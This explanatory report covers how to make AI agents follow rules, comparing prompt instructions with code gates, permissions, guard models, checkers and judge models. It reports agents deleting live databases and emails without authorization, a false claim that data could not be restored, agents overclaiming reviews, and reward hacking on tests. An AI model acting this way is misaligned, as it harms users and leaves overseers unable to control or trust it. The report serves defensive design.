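The last row overstates the effect of time because a reply at turn 50 had to satisfy three rules, while a reply at turn 1 had to satisfy only one. But once all three rules applied, models that had received them one at a time did worse than models that had received them together.

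When a user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its initial level and then fell again, often faster than before. Models can evidently still follow a recent rule late in a conversation. Few airline customers write 50 messages, but an agent's context also fills with tool results. *SEQUOR* did not test whether tool results also reduce accuracy.

### Remedies within the prompt

Models follow recent rules better in long conversations, so one remedy is to repeat the rules. Kutomanov's review of earlier research describes two tests of this. In MMMT-IF, a test in which rules build up over as many as 20 turns of questions about images, models followed a larger share of the rules, by 22.3 percentage points on average, when all the rules were repeated at the end of the input. In a 2026 study by Mittal, which combined rules about form with other tasks, repeating the instruction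 at the end of the prompt restored compliance to between 90% and 100% in many cases. The harness can repeat the rules automatically, but this makes the input longer for each request.

Changing the order of the rules is less dependable. In IFScale, models favoured words near the top of the list, most strongly when the list had 150 to 200 words. Vasileva found almost no effect of position among up to twelve rules. Other studies in Kutomanov's review found that some models favour early items and others late ones. When Anand and Chattaraj sorted twenty rules by category, the two weaker models' scores changed by a point and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 63% to 50%.

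Format makes little difference for most models. Eliav wrote the same rules as markdown, plain text, prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. But Gemini 3.5 Flash scored up to 18 points lower with prose than with plain text, and many of its replies contained a fragment of what looked like internal rule-checking instead of the essay. The effect of moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message varied by model. The share of rules followed rose 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, fell 8.7 points for Gemini and did not clearly change for Claude Sonnet 5. Builders therefore have to test placement on the model they use, and again after switching models.

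A model can also rewrite the rules. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group them by type, merge those that overlapped, state a priority where two conflicted, and turn the result into a numbered checklist with a final reminder to verify every item. The rewrite happens once for each set of rules, so it adds no further model call when a customer writes. Across sets of 8 to 20 rules, it changed the share of rules followed as follows:

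| Model that follows the rules | Change | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (weakest) | +11.0 points | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.3 points | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (strongest) | −1.2 points | No, consistent with no effect |

Neither padding the prompt to a similar length nor sorting the rules without rewriting them helped GPT-5-mini much, so the gain seems to come from the rewriting itself. In a smaller test of nine models from three companies, weaker models generally gained more, though this pattern did not hold for the very weakest.

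Even after the rewrite, GPT-5-mini followed only 32% of the rules when given twenty, up from 20%. When two rules can't both be followed, a note giving one priority doesn't let the model follow both. Anand and Chattaraj also did not compare the rewrite with a prompt written by a competent person. A builder who merges duplicates and settles conflicts by hand may already have most of the benefit.

In Vasileva's test of three models, telling a model to plan before it writes did not help, but raising its output limit did. With the larger limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below 50% at five rules instead of three. Xu and colleagues likewise found that turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, raised the share of replies in which Qwen3.5 27B followed every format rule from 22% to 38%, but its output grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

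The builder can also reduce the number of rules that apply at one time. When *LIFT* kept the number of rules per section fixed, adding rules elsewhere in the document had only a mild effect on the strongest models, though smaller models kept getting worse. *AGENTIF* reports that models rarely follow very long instructions perfectly and suggests dividing a task into parts with shorter instructions. The airline agent could use one model call to decide whether a ticket is refundable and another to write the reply, each with only the rules it needs.

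However, each extra call adds another chance of a mistake. Suppose the builder divides twenty rules among four calls, and each call has a 2% chance of a mistake unrelated to the rules. If the shorter prompts raise the success rate per rule from 98% to 99.5%, the task succeeds 83% of the time, compared with 65% for a single call. If the rate per rule stays at 98%, dividing the task lowers its success rate to 62%.

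## Rules in the prompt compared with rules enforced in code

In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing. The customer, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with the agent. He is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters during a freeze on changes. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

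The warnings may have made a deletion less likely, but nothing in the software prevented one. The app used a single database for both development and live use, and the agent could write to it. Replit has since separated the development and live databases. According to Replit's documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. If the agent changes the structure of the development database, such as by deleting a column, Replit makes the same change to the live database when the user publishes the app. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

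Both the customer and the hosting company have given first-hand accounts of a similar deletion in April 2026. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a login problem in a test environment and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also let the agent delete the storage volume that held the live database. The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds. Crane had to use a three-month-old backup until the hosting company, Railway, recovered the data.

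The rule that the agent later quoted from its prompt forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but did not mention databases. A prompt can therefore fail because nobody foresaw a case, as well as because the model ignores an instruction. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion in either case. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed but the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane says that every token had full access.

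An agent can also lose a rule from its prompt during a run. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent lost that rule, apparently while compressing a large inbox to fit its context, and started deleting emails.

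Better models do not reliably solve the problem. SmarterArticles also describes AuthorizationBench, an October 2026 test of four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three harnesses. The agents took at least one unauthorized action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and this rate did not correlate with how often they completed their tasks. The test focuses on situations where agents are likely to exceed their authorization, so 19.2% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

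Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls reliance on prompt instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement. She recommends keeping them as guidance, but enforcing a rule in code whenever it can be defined precisely enough.

### Permissions and separate environments

Permissions determine which tools and data an agent can use. The builder lists the permissions the task requires, creates a credential with only those, and stores every other credential where the agent's tools can't read it. If the airline agent's credential allows it to read bookings but not cancel them, the agent can't cancel a ticket, whatever text the model produces.

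That also blocks cancellations the policy allows. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that ordinary permissions do not depend on the details of a request or on what happened earlier in the run. An agent may need permission to read customer records and to send email, and together those two permissions let it email the records to an outsider.

A separate environment also limits the damage an agent can do, because the agent works on a copy and its changes reach the live system only through a process it doesn't control. This suits an agent that writes code, but an airline agent has to change live bookings while the customer waits.

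### Output restricted to a schema

A schema formally describes the fields in a tool call and the values each field accepts. To enforce it, a program finds the tokens that could continue the text into a valid call and sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the softmax gives the excluded tokens a probability of exactly zero, which no instruction in a prompt can do.

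Suppose a schema requires the agent to choose "cancel" or "refuse". The model's scores are 3 for "Sure", 2 for "cancel" and 1 for "refuse". Without the schema, the model begins with "Sure" 67% of the time, which makes the call invalid. With the schema, it picks "cancel" 73% of the time and "refuse" 27%. Every call now has a valid form, but most still cancel the ticket. Similarly, a schema that requires a purchase date doesn't ensure that the date is correct.

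The harness can also change the schema during the run. If it looks up a booking and finds a basic fare bought three days ago, it can remove "cancel" from the options. The schema then enforces the airline's rule, but only because other code has already checked the booking.

### Gates before writes

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It makes no changes and calls no model. For the airline's rule on basic fares, a gate could look like this:

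```
check(tool, arguments, database, clock):

    if tool is not "cancel_booking":
        return allow

    booking = database.find(arguments.booking_number)
    if booking is missing:
        return reject: "No booking has this number."

    age = clock.now - booking.purchase_time
    if booking.fare is "basic" and age > 24 hours:
        return reject: "This basic fare is past the 24-hour limit.
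                        Explain the rule or hand over to staff."

    return allow
```

When the agent tries to cancel the $420 ticket, the harness runs this check before the cancel function. The ticket is 72 hours old, so the check rejects the call and the booking stays active. The model receives the rejection message instead of the tool's usual result and can explain the refusal to the customer.

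The purchase time comes from the database and the current time from the server's clock, so a customer who misstates the purchase date can't change the result. The refund tool needs its own check, because the agent could otherwise refund $420 without cancelling anything. If the airline controls the code of its cancel function, it can put the check inside the function, where it will also apply to every other program that cancels bookings.

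The builder has to decide what happens when a gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call go ahead, to avoid blocking valid actions. For refunds, rejecting the call seems the better default, since staff can issue a late refund more easily than they can recover a wrong one.

With a clear rule in the prompt, the earlier example still had a 0.25% chance of a forbidden cancellation. The gate reduces that chance to zero if its code matches the policy, the database is correct and no other tool can cancel a booking. The builder can test the code with a few cases, such as a basic fare bought 23 hours ago and one bought 25 hours ago, but no comparable set of tests could show that a prompt always works.

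### Guard models

A guard model can apply a policy that nobody has turned into code. In *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the guard receives the user's request, the proposed tool call, the policy, the tool's definition and the visible state of the system. It returns one of five levels, from "pass" to "block", and in the main tests only "block" stopped the call.

The guard is a language model, so it sometimes allows a violation or blocks a valid action. It also adds a model call to every action it checks. Baracaldo advises against using the same model for the agent and the guard, since both could fail in the same way.

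### Human approval

The harness can pause before an action that is hard to undo and ask a person to approve it. It shows the person the proposed call and the relevant records, and runs exactly that call if they approve. The agent must not be able to supply the approval itself. For example, Railway's command for deleting files from a storage volume won't run when an AI agent calls it.

Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers who face many requests under time pressure may approve them without much thought. A request can also look harmless when the violation happened earlier in the run. Approval therefore works best for a small number of important actions, with the earlier steps on display. (Whether it is worth the staff time depends on the cost of a mistake.)

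Making an action reversible can reduce the need for approval. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway delayed storage volume deletions made through its website by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. According to Abdelwahab, the delay now applies to both.

### What gates added on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues tested four gates on the 50 airline tasks in tau2-bench. The gates enforced the cancellation rules, the baggage allowance and a ban on changing the number of passengers, and made the agent read a record before changing it. The agent had the airline's policy in its prompt in every condition, so the results show what gates add to a prompt.

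| Model | Runs per task | Success with prompt only | Success with prompt and gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, replication | 15 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The result for GPT-4o mini is fairly solid because the replication gave almost the same gain. The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain because it has no replication and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Still, the gates rejected at least one call in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs, so the stronger model also attempted changes that the rules forbade.

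Gates also made GPT-4o mini more consistent, raising its pass^5 from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks on which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be chance.

The four gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the task's reference solution, and counted the rejection as correct if the reference solution also avoided the change the call would have made.

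| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| No change to passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate blocked 40 changes that the task required. It would have blocked them on every attempt, because code applies a wrong rule as consistently as a right one. Reddy and colleagues credit almost all of the overall gain to the cancellation gate. In a larger set of five gates, it was the only one whose removal reduced success. The drop was only 2 points, so the other gates may also have contributed.

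In one task, a simulated customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. In tests with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, agents with gates solved this task in 16 out of 16 runs, while agents without them solved it in at most one out of 16. A firmer instruction would not have helped a model that believed the customer's false claim, although an instruction to look up the date might have.

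For other violations, a better prompt might work instead, but Reddy and colleagues did not test one that stressed the rules in the gates. Part of the gain may also have come from the rejection messages, which told the agent what was wrong. The researchers wrote the gates for the same policy and tested them on the same tasks, so new tasks would be a better test.

### Prompts compared with guard models

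Shang and colleagues built PolicyGym, a test with ten types of rule, including spending limits, time windows and approval by two people. Half of its 1,374 test cases contain a request designed to make the agent break a rule, and the other half contain a legitimate request. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows how often violations went through in scenarios similar to the guard's training data and in other scenarios. The last column covers only the similar scenarios.

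| Setup | Violations, similar scenarios | Violations, other scenarios | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 99.3% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Guard: Qwen3-14B, untrained | 19.6% | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Guard: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Guard: Qwen3-14B, trained | 8.2% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

Putting the policy in the prompt prevented most violations without a second model. The untrained guard prevented fewer violations than the prompt did, and only the trained guard clearly beat the prompt in both kinds of scenario. Training made the guard stricter in general, so it also blocked about twice as many legitimate requests as it had before training, though fewer than the agent refused with the policy in its prompt.

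The guards judged actions from an agent that had not been given the policy, so the results do not measure how well a prompt and a guard work together. If the prompt and the guard failed independently, about 1.2% of violations would get through (0.148 × 0.082). The real figure is probably higher, because violations that are hard for the agent to recognize may also be hard for the guard.

PolicyGym does not compare guards with complete checks in code either. Shang and colleagues included only test cases that a program could judge, though the program could use records made after the action, which a gate would not have. They say that a builder who has complete checks can use them directly. For a precise rule such as the 24-hour limit, a few lines of code are better than a trained guard that misses 8% of violations.

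### Rules that depend on missing facts

Some agents break rules because they lack the facts needed to apply them. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe an employee who asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of its three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may see, but nothing visible to the agent marks it as restricted.

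Wu and Gong gave five models 60 such cases and 60 safe ones. Without the company's rules, the models committed violations in 95.3% of the risky cases. The prompt had told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised that figure. Adding the rules cut the rate to 40.7%, but the models still had no information about which files were restricted or which contacts had left. With the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed violations in 25% of the risky cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

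They also built an enforcement program with access to those missing facts. Before an email or file leaves the company, the program checks who would receive which information against the restrictions. It classified 93% of the runs correctly, catching 267 of 304 violations and raising five false alarms. A filter that checked only for suspicious content, such as salary figures, classified 68.8% correctly.

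The test favoured the program because the benchmark gave it complete and accurate records. Wu and Gong also did not compare it with a model that had both the rules and the facts, so some of its advantage may come from the facts rather than the code. For the airline, a rule against refunds during a fraud investigation would fail in the same way if only the fraud department's system listed the investigations. The builder would have to connect that system to the agent or to the gate, and a gate would then apply the rule every time.

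### Blocked requests and rules that don't fit in code

Every check that can make mistakes will block some legitimate requests. If the airline receives 190 legitimate requests a day, a check that wrongly blocks 7.5% of them stops about 14 customers a day.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of calls in a run. When Shang and colleagues tried their guard on records from a different set of agents, it blocked at least one call in 12 of 18 runs of roughly 15 calls each that had followed all the rules. If a guard wrongly blocks each call with a 7% probability, independently of the others, it will interrupt about 66% of 15-call runs (1 − 0.93¹⁵).

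Code avoids such errors only where someone can state the rule exactly. A gate can compare a date with a limit, but it can't judge whether a family emergency deserves an exception. The airline can have a member of staff make that judgment and record it in the booking, and the gate can then allow a late cancellation only if the booking contains a record of an approved exception.

Some precise rules depend on earlier steps. For example, an agent might have to verify a customer's identity before changing a booking. A gate can enforce this rule if the harness records each successful identity check and passes the record to the gate.

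If a language model translates the whole policy into code, a person should check the result, because a gate applies a mistranslated rule just as strictly as a correct one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a test in which models translated descriptions into a formal planning language. Only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning, though airline rules may be easier to translate.

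Gates add little where the tools already enforce the rules. In tau2-bench's retail tasks, the cancel function itself checks whether an order is still pending. On eight of these tasks, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

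### Blocked agents that still fail the task

A gate can block a wrong action without getting the task done. In one of the airline tasks, GPT-4o mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs. *The Verifier Tax* takes its title from the wider cost of checking actions: conversations become longer and more expensive, and the agent may still fail.

*The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested checks that block forbidden actions, using two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and retail tasks from tau-bench. The checks stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and within the rules. After a blocked action, GPT-OSS-20B recovered in 21% of cases on simpler tasks, and recovery was close to zero on complex retail tasks.

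A gate's effect on success depends on how often the agent recovers after being blocked, which could explain why those results seem to contradict the gains that Reddy and colleagues found. Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden cancellation in 20 of 100 runs, and all 20 would fail without a gate. If the agent recovers 21% of the time, a gate turns about four of those failures into successes. In the other 16, the customer still doesn't get the right answer, but the booking stays intact. If the gate also blocks valid actions in more than four other runs, the overall success rate may fall.

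Dantas and colleagues note that the evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study and needs replication, and they rate its certainty as very low. A stronger model may recover from rejections more often. The builder can also help by stating in the rejection message what the agent may do next, and by having the harness pass the customer to staff after a second identical rejection.

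## Checking results, and what a checker's own errors cost

A gate blocks actions that break a rule, but an agent can follow every rule and still get the task wrong, for example by rebooking a customer on the wrong day. A checker tests the result so the agent or a member of staff can correct an error before it does harm. Checkers make mistakes too, and one that rejects a lot of correct work can make a system less reliable than it would be without a checker.

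### What can serve as a check

The table ranks the main kinds of check by how much certainty a pass provides.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | A formal statement that doesn't match what the user needs |
| Compiler | The code has a valid form | Code that does the wrong thing |
| Tests | The code gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Errors on all other inputs |
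| Recalculation | The values follow from the formulas | A formula that answers the wrong question |
| Final database state | The right records changed | Skipped steps and false messages to the customer |
| Comparison with sources | A source supports the statement | Errors in the source, and facts the reply leaves out |
| Judge model | Another model finds the result acceptable | Errors that look plausible |
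| Person | Someone finds the result acceptable | Errors that a hurried reviewer overlooks |

The strongest checks need an exact statement of what counts as correct, and that statement can be wrong. Suppose the airline proves that its refund program never refunds a basic fare after 24 hours. If the programmer wrote that statement to count the hours from departure instead of purchase, the proof is still valid, but the program follows the wrong rule.

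Most tasks need several checks. For an airline refund, a program can recalculate the amount and confirm in the database that the payment went out only once. It can also compare any deadline in the reply with the airline's policy page, though it will approve an outdated deadline if the page is outdated too. A judge model or a person has to decide whether the reply is sympathetic.

The final database state doesn't show how the agent reached it, as in the earlier example of a skipped identity check. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs of a task to deliver audio clips. In both, the tool rejected the first attempt because the agent did not yet have permission. One agent admitted that the attempt had failed, and the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later got permission and delivered them, so a check of the final state gave both runs full marks. Advani cites research by Cao and colleagues,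 who found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks, in 27% to 78% of the runs that tau-bench counts as successes.

People can check almost anything, but not consistently. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research group METR had maintainers of three open-source projects review 47 human-written code changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers weren't told this, and they approved only 68% of the changes. They worked without their usual automated tools, which may have made them more cautious.

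### Why an agent's report of success is not a check

An agent that misreads a purchase date may issue a wrong refund and then, because of the same misreading, report that the refund was correct. An agent may also report work it never did.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files.

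The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed far more of them than agents that had opened every file.

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened without mentioning it | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 76.8% |

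The agents that admitted a gap missed the most, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues built the five review tasks to require thorough reading, so these rates probably overstate the problem for simpler work. A judge model also sorted the reports, although a program determined which files each agent had opened.

An agent's report of success can still be some evidence that it succeeded. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, gave three agents 75 attempts each. The best agent claimed success 57 times and was right 54 times, while another claimed success 49 times and was right 36 times. A separate check of the results was needed to know which agent to believe.

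### Passing tests without doing the task

Even when an agent has run real tests, they may not cover what the user asked for. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong branch, leaving the request incomplete.

An agent can also write code that passes the tests and does little else. Suppose the airline asks a coding agent for a refund calculator and provides tests for four bookings. The agent could write a table of those four bookings and their refunds, which would pass every test but fail on any other booking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists this shortcut along with others, such as changing the tests or their expected results.

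In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far test results can overstate the quality of code. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined them. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden one might join them, group the rows and filter the groups. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One agent had built a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers.

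The gap between visible and hidden test results was larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only a small part of the variation. On tasks that required over 25,000 lines, the largest gap was 100 points, meaning the program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, but it also includes ordinary bugs, since features that work separately can fail together without any attempt to exploit the tests.

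Newer models don't necessarily exploit tests less. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at the highest rate of any model publicly tested until then. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR's estimate of how long a task the model can handle ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating.

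To make this harder, the builder can store the tests where the agent can't edit them and hide some of them. *EvilGenie* (2025) withholds a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Hidden tests like these would expose a program that only looks up memorized answers. Tests that combine features, like those in SpecBench, can also expose a program whose parts don't work together. Someone should also read a sample of transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute does this by hand for all its published capability evaluations, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

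Code can pass legitimate tests and still be unacceptable. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for their tendency to reject good work. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work after a review.

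Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some of their tests reject correct code because they require details that the task description never mentions. Others check so little that incomplete code passes.

### The reliability of a checked step

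A checker can miss a wrong result or reject a correct one, and the attempted repair can succeed or do damage. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, combines these possibilities in one formula. Suppose the agent gets a step right with probability p, and a checker then examines it. Four rates describe what happens next:

- the catch rate c, the probability that the checker flags a wrong step
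- the fix rate r, the probability that the agent repairs a wrong step once the checker has flagged it
- the false-alarm rate f, the probability that the checker flags a correct step
- the breakage rate b, the probability that the agent damages a correct step after a false alarm

A step can end up correct in three ways. It was correct and the checker accepted it, with probability p(1 − f). It was correct and survived a false alarm, with probability pf(1 − b). Or it was wrong and the agent repaired it, with probability (1 − p)cr. The sum of these is the reliability of a checked step:

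p' = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The success rate for n independent steps is then (p')ⁿ instead of pⁿ. The table compares two checkers for the earlier agent, which gets each step right 95% of the time and completes 60% of ten-step tasks without a checker.

| | Accurate checker | Inaccurate checker |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate c | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fix rate r | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| False-alarm rate f | 0.02 | 0.1 |
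| Breakage rate b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reliability per step p' | 97.05% | 91.5% |
| Success over ten steps | 74% | 41% |

In 1,000 steps, the agent gets 950 right and 50 wrong. With the accurate checker, it repairs 30 of the wrong steps and damages about 10 of the correct ones. With the inaccurate checker, it repairs about 13 and damages about 48. A false-alarm rate of 10% does so much harm because correct steps outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

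Checking therefore helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb, and this condition is harder to meet when the agent is better. If a new model gets each step right 99% of the time, it makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 steps. The accurate checker from the table would repair six of them but damage about 10 correct steps, so the agent's success over ten steps would fall from 90% to 87%. A builder who changes the model should therefore measure all four rates again.

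If flagged steps go to staff instead of back to the agent, the breakage rate should be much lower, but staff have to examine the false alarms. In this example, the accurate checker raises 59 flags in 1,000 steps at p = 0.95, and 19 of them are false alarms.

The formula assumes that every step has the same rates. The steps that an agent gets wrong may also be the hardest to check, so a catch rate measured on easy errors will be too high. The formula also covers only one round of repair, whereas a harness can keep retrying until a check passes.

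### The Leni study

Dastidar's July 2026 study measured most of these rates in a commercial product from Leni, which sells an AI business analyst. Dastidar is Leni's founder and chief executive, and Leni's staff tested their own company's product in March and April 2026.

The main test was SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of 400 spreadsheet tasks in which every cell of the answer has to be right. Claude Opus 4.6 edited each spreadsheet using a software library that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them, so the model couldn't check their results. Leni's harness then recalculated the file in LibreOffice and read the values back. A small model trained by Leni for this purpose checked the values against the task. If it flagged an error, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to fix the error and the small model checked again, for at most two rounds.

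| Setup | Success on 400 tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a three-line prompt | 80.25% | |
| With Leni's prompt and harness | 89.75% | +9.5 points |
| With the checking loop as well | 91.25% | +1.5 points |

The loop ran on 397 tasks, of which 357 already had correct answers and 40 had wrong ones. The checker flagged eight of the wrong answers (a catch rate of 20%), and the agent repaired six of those (a fix rate of 75%). The checker flagged none of the correct answers, although the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1%. Most of the repaired errors were formulas that LibreOffice evaluated differently than the model had assumed, or values in the wrong format.

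These rates suggest that Leni could gain up to 8 points by catching the 32 missed errors, but only half a point by fixing the two failed repairs. Recalculation can show that a formula gives 420, but the small model still has to detect that the task required 240.

The study doesn't separate the prompt's effect from the harness's, so the 9.5 points don't show which matters more. The middle setup also had the model validate its own work, so some of those points may come from checking. The 80.25% is a public leaderboard result that Leni did not reproduce. Dastidar treats differences below about 3 points between runs as unresolved, though the six repairs are a direct count within one run. Dastidar also reports that 26 tasks went through the loop a second time after the agent had changed its output, which is hard to reconcile with only eight flags.

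Leni also ran tests on GAIA and BullshitBench. On GAIA, success rose from an estimated 60% to 75.2%, and the checking loop contributed about 1 point, compared with another estimated score. Leni had earlier reported 77.6%, but that figure included the best of several attempts on some tasks. BullshitBench contains 100 professional questions based on invented facts. Leni's harness made the agent split each question into claims, and a small trained model judged whether each claim was valid. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of questions correctly rejected rose from 87% to 97%. The system also answered all 100 legitimate questions in a separate set, but those questions weren't designed to look suspicious.

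### Independence of the checker

A model that checks its own work is likely to repeat the reasoning behind the original mistake. When Leni had Claude Opus 4.6 check its own spreadsheets in place of the small trained model, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. On BullshitBench, correct rejections fell by 4 to 5 points. These were single runs, and a difference of four tasks could be due to chance. Leni's small model was also trained for checking, so its advantage may have come from that training rather than from its independence. To separate the two, Leni would have to test a general model from another company as the checker.

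*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from tests of 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems. It defines a checker's gain as the accuracy of the answers the checker accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of answers right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 90% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of about 10 points. If the checker instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain is under 3 points.

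Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and generally helped most when the checker came from a different model family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical problems, where a wrong answer is easier to recognize, and less on factual questions.

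In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system in which separate critics can veto plans, code and results. Their company, Isotopes AI, claims that the system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them, at an extra cost of 38.6%. The 90% figure isn't comparable with Leni's 20%, because Leni's test had an answer key that revealed the errors its checker missed. In live sessions, someone has to find those errors by hand.

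### Errors of judge models

Judge models often accept a wrong result if it looks finished. Advani tested whether five of them could detect runs in which a customer-service agent falsely claimed success. None scored above 0.65 on the measure of discrimination used earlier, where 0.50 is chance. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, whatever the agent had done.

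If staff reviewed the 10% of runs that the best judge rated most suspicious, they would find 13% of the false claims, barely more than the 10% expected from a random selection. A simple classifier based on word frequencies found 72%, but half of its flags were false alarms, and it performed much worse when moved from airline to retail tasks. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better. The airline could check whether a claim was true directly by querying its database.

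Judges can also be too lenient about rules that a program could check. When Harada and colleagues gave models five rules for a piece of writing, 57% of replies followed them all according to a program's check, but GPT-4o as a judge passed 82%.

Several biases recur in research on judge models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured answers because of their position in a list, length or tone, and favoured their own answers over other models'. Research cited in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that judges prefer fluent answers to more accurate ones and, unlike people, penalize expressions of uncertainty. An airline agent's reply that it can't confirm a refund may therefore score lower than a reply with a made-up refund date.

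Judges may also favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that some of this preference may be justified, because those models sometimes give the better answer. Tasks with known answers can separate justified preference from bias.

A builder can reduce position bias by presenting the answers in both orders. But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that neither this nor a panel of judges removes a bias that all the judges share. In that study, the model judges' verbosity ratings mostly tracked text length, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

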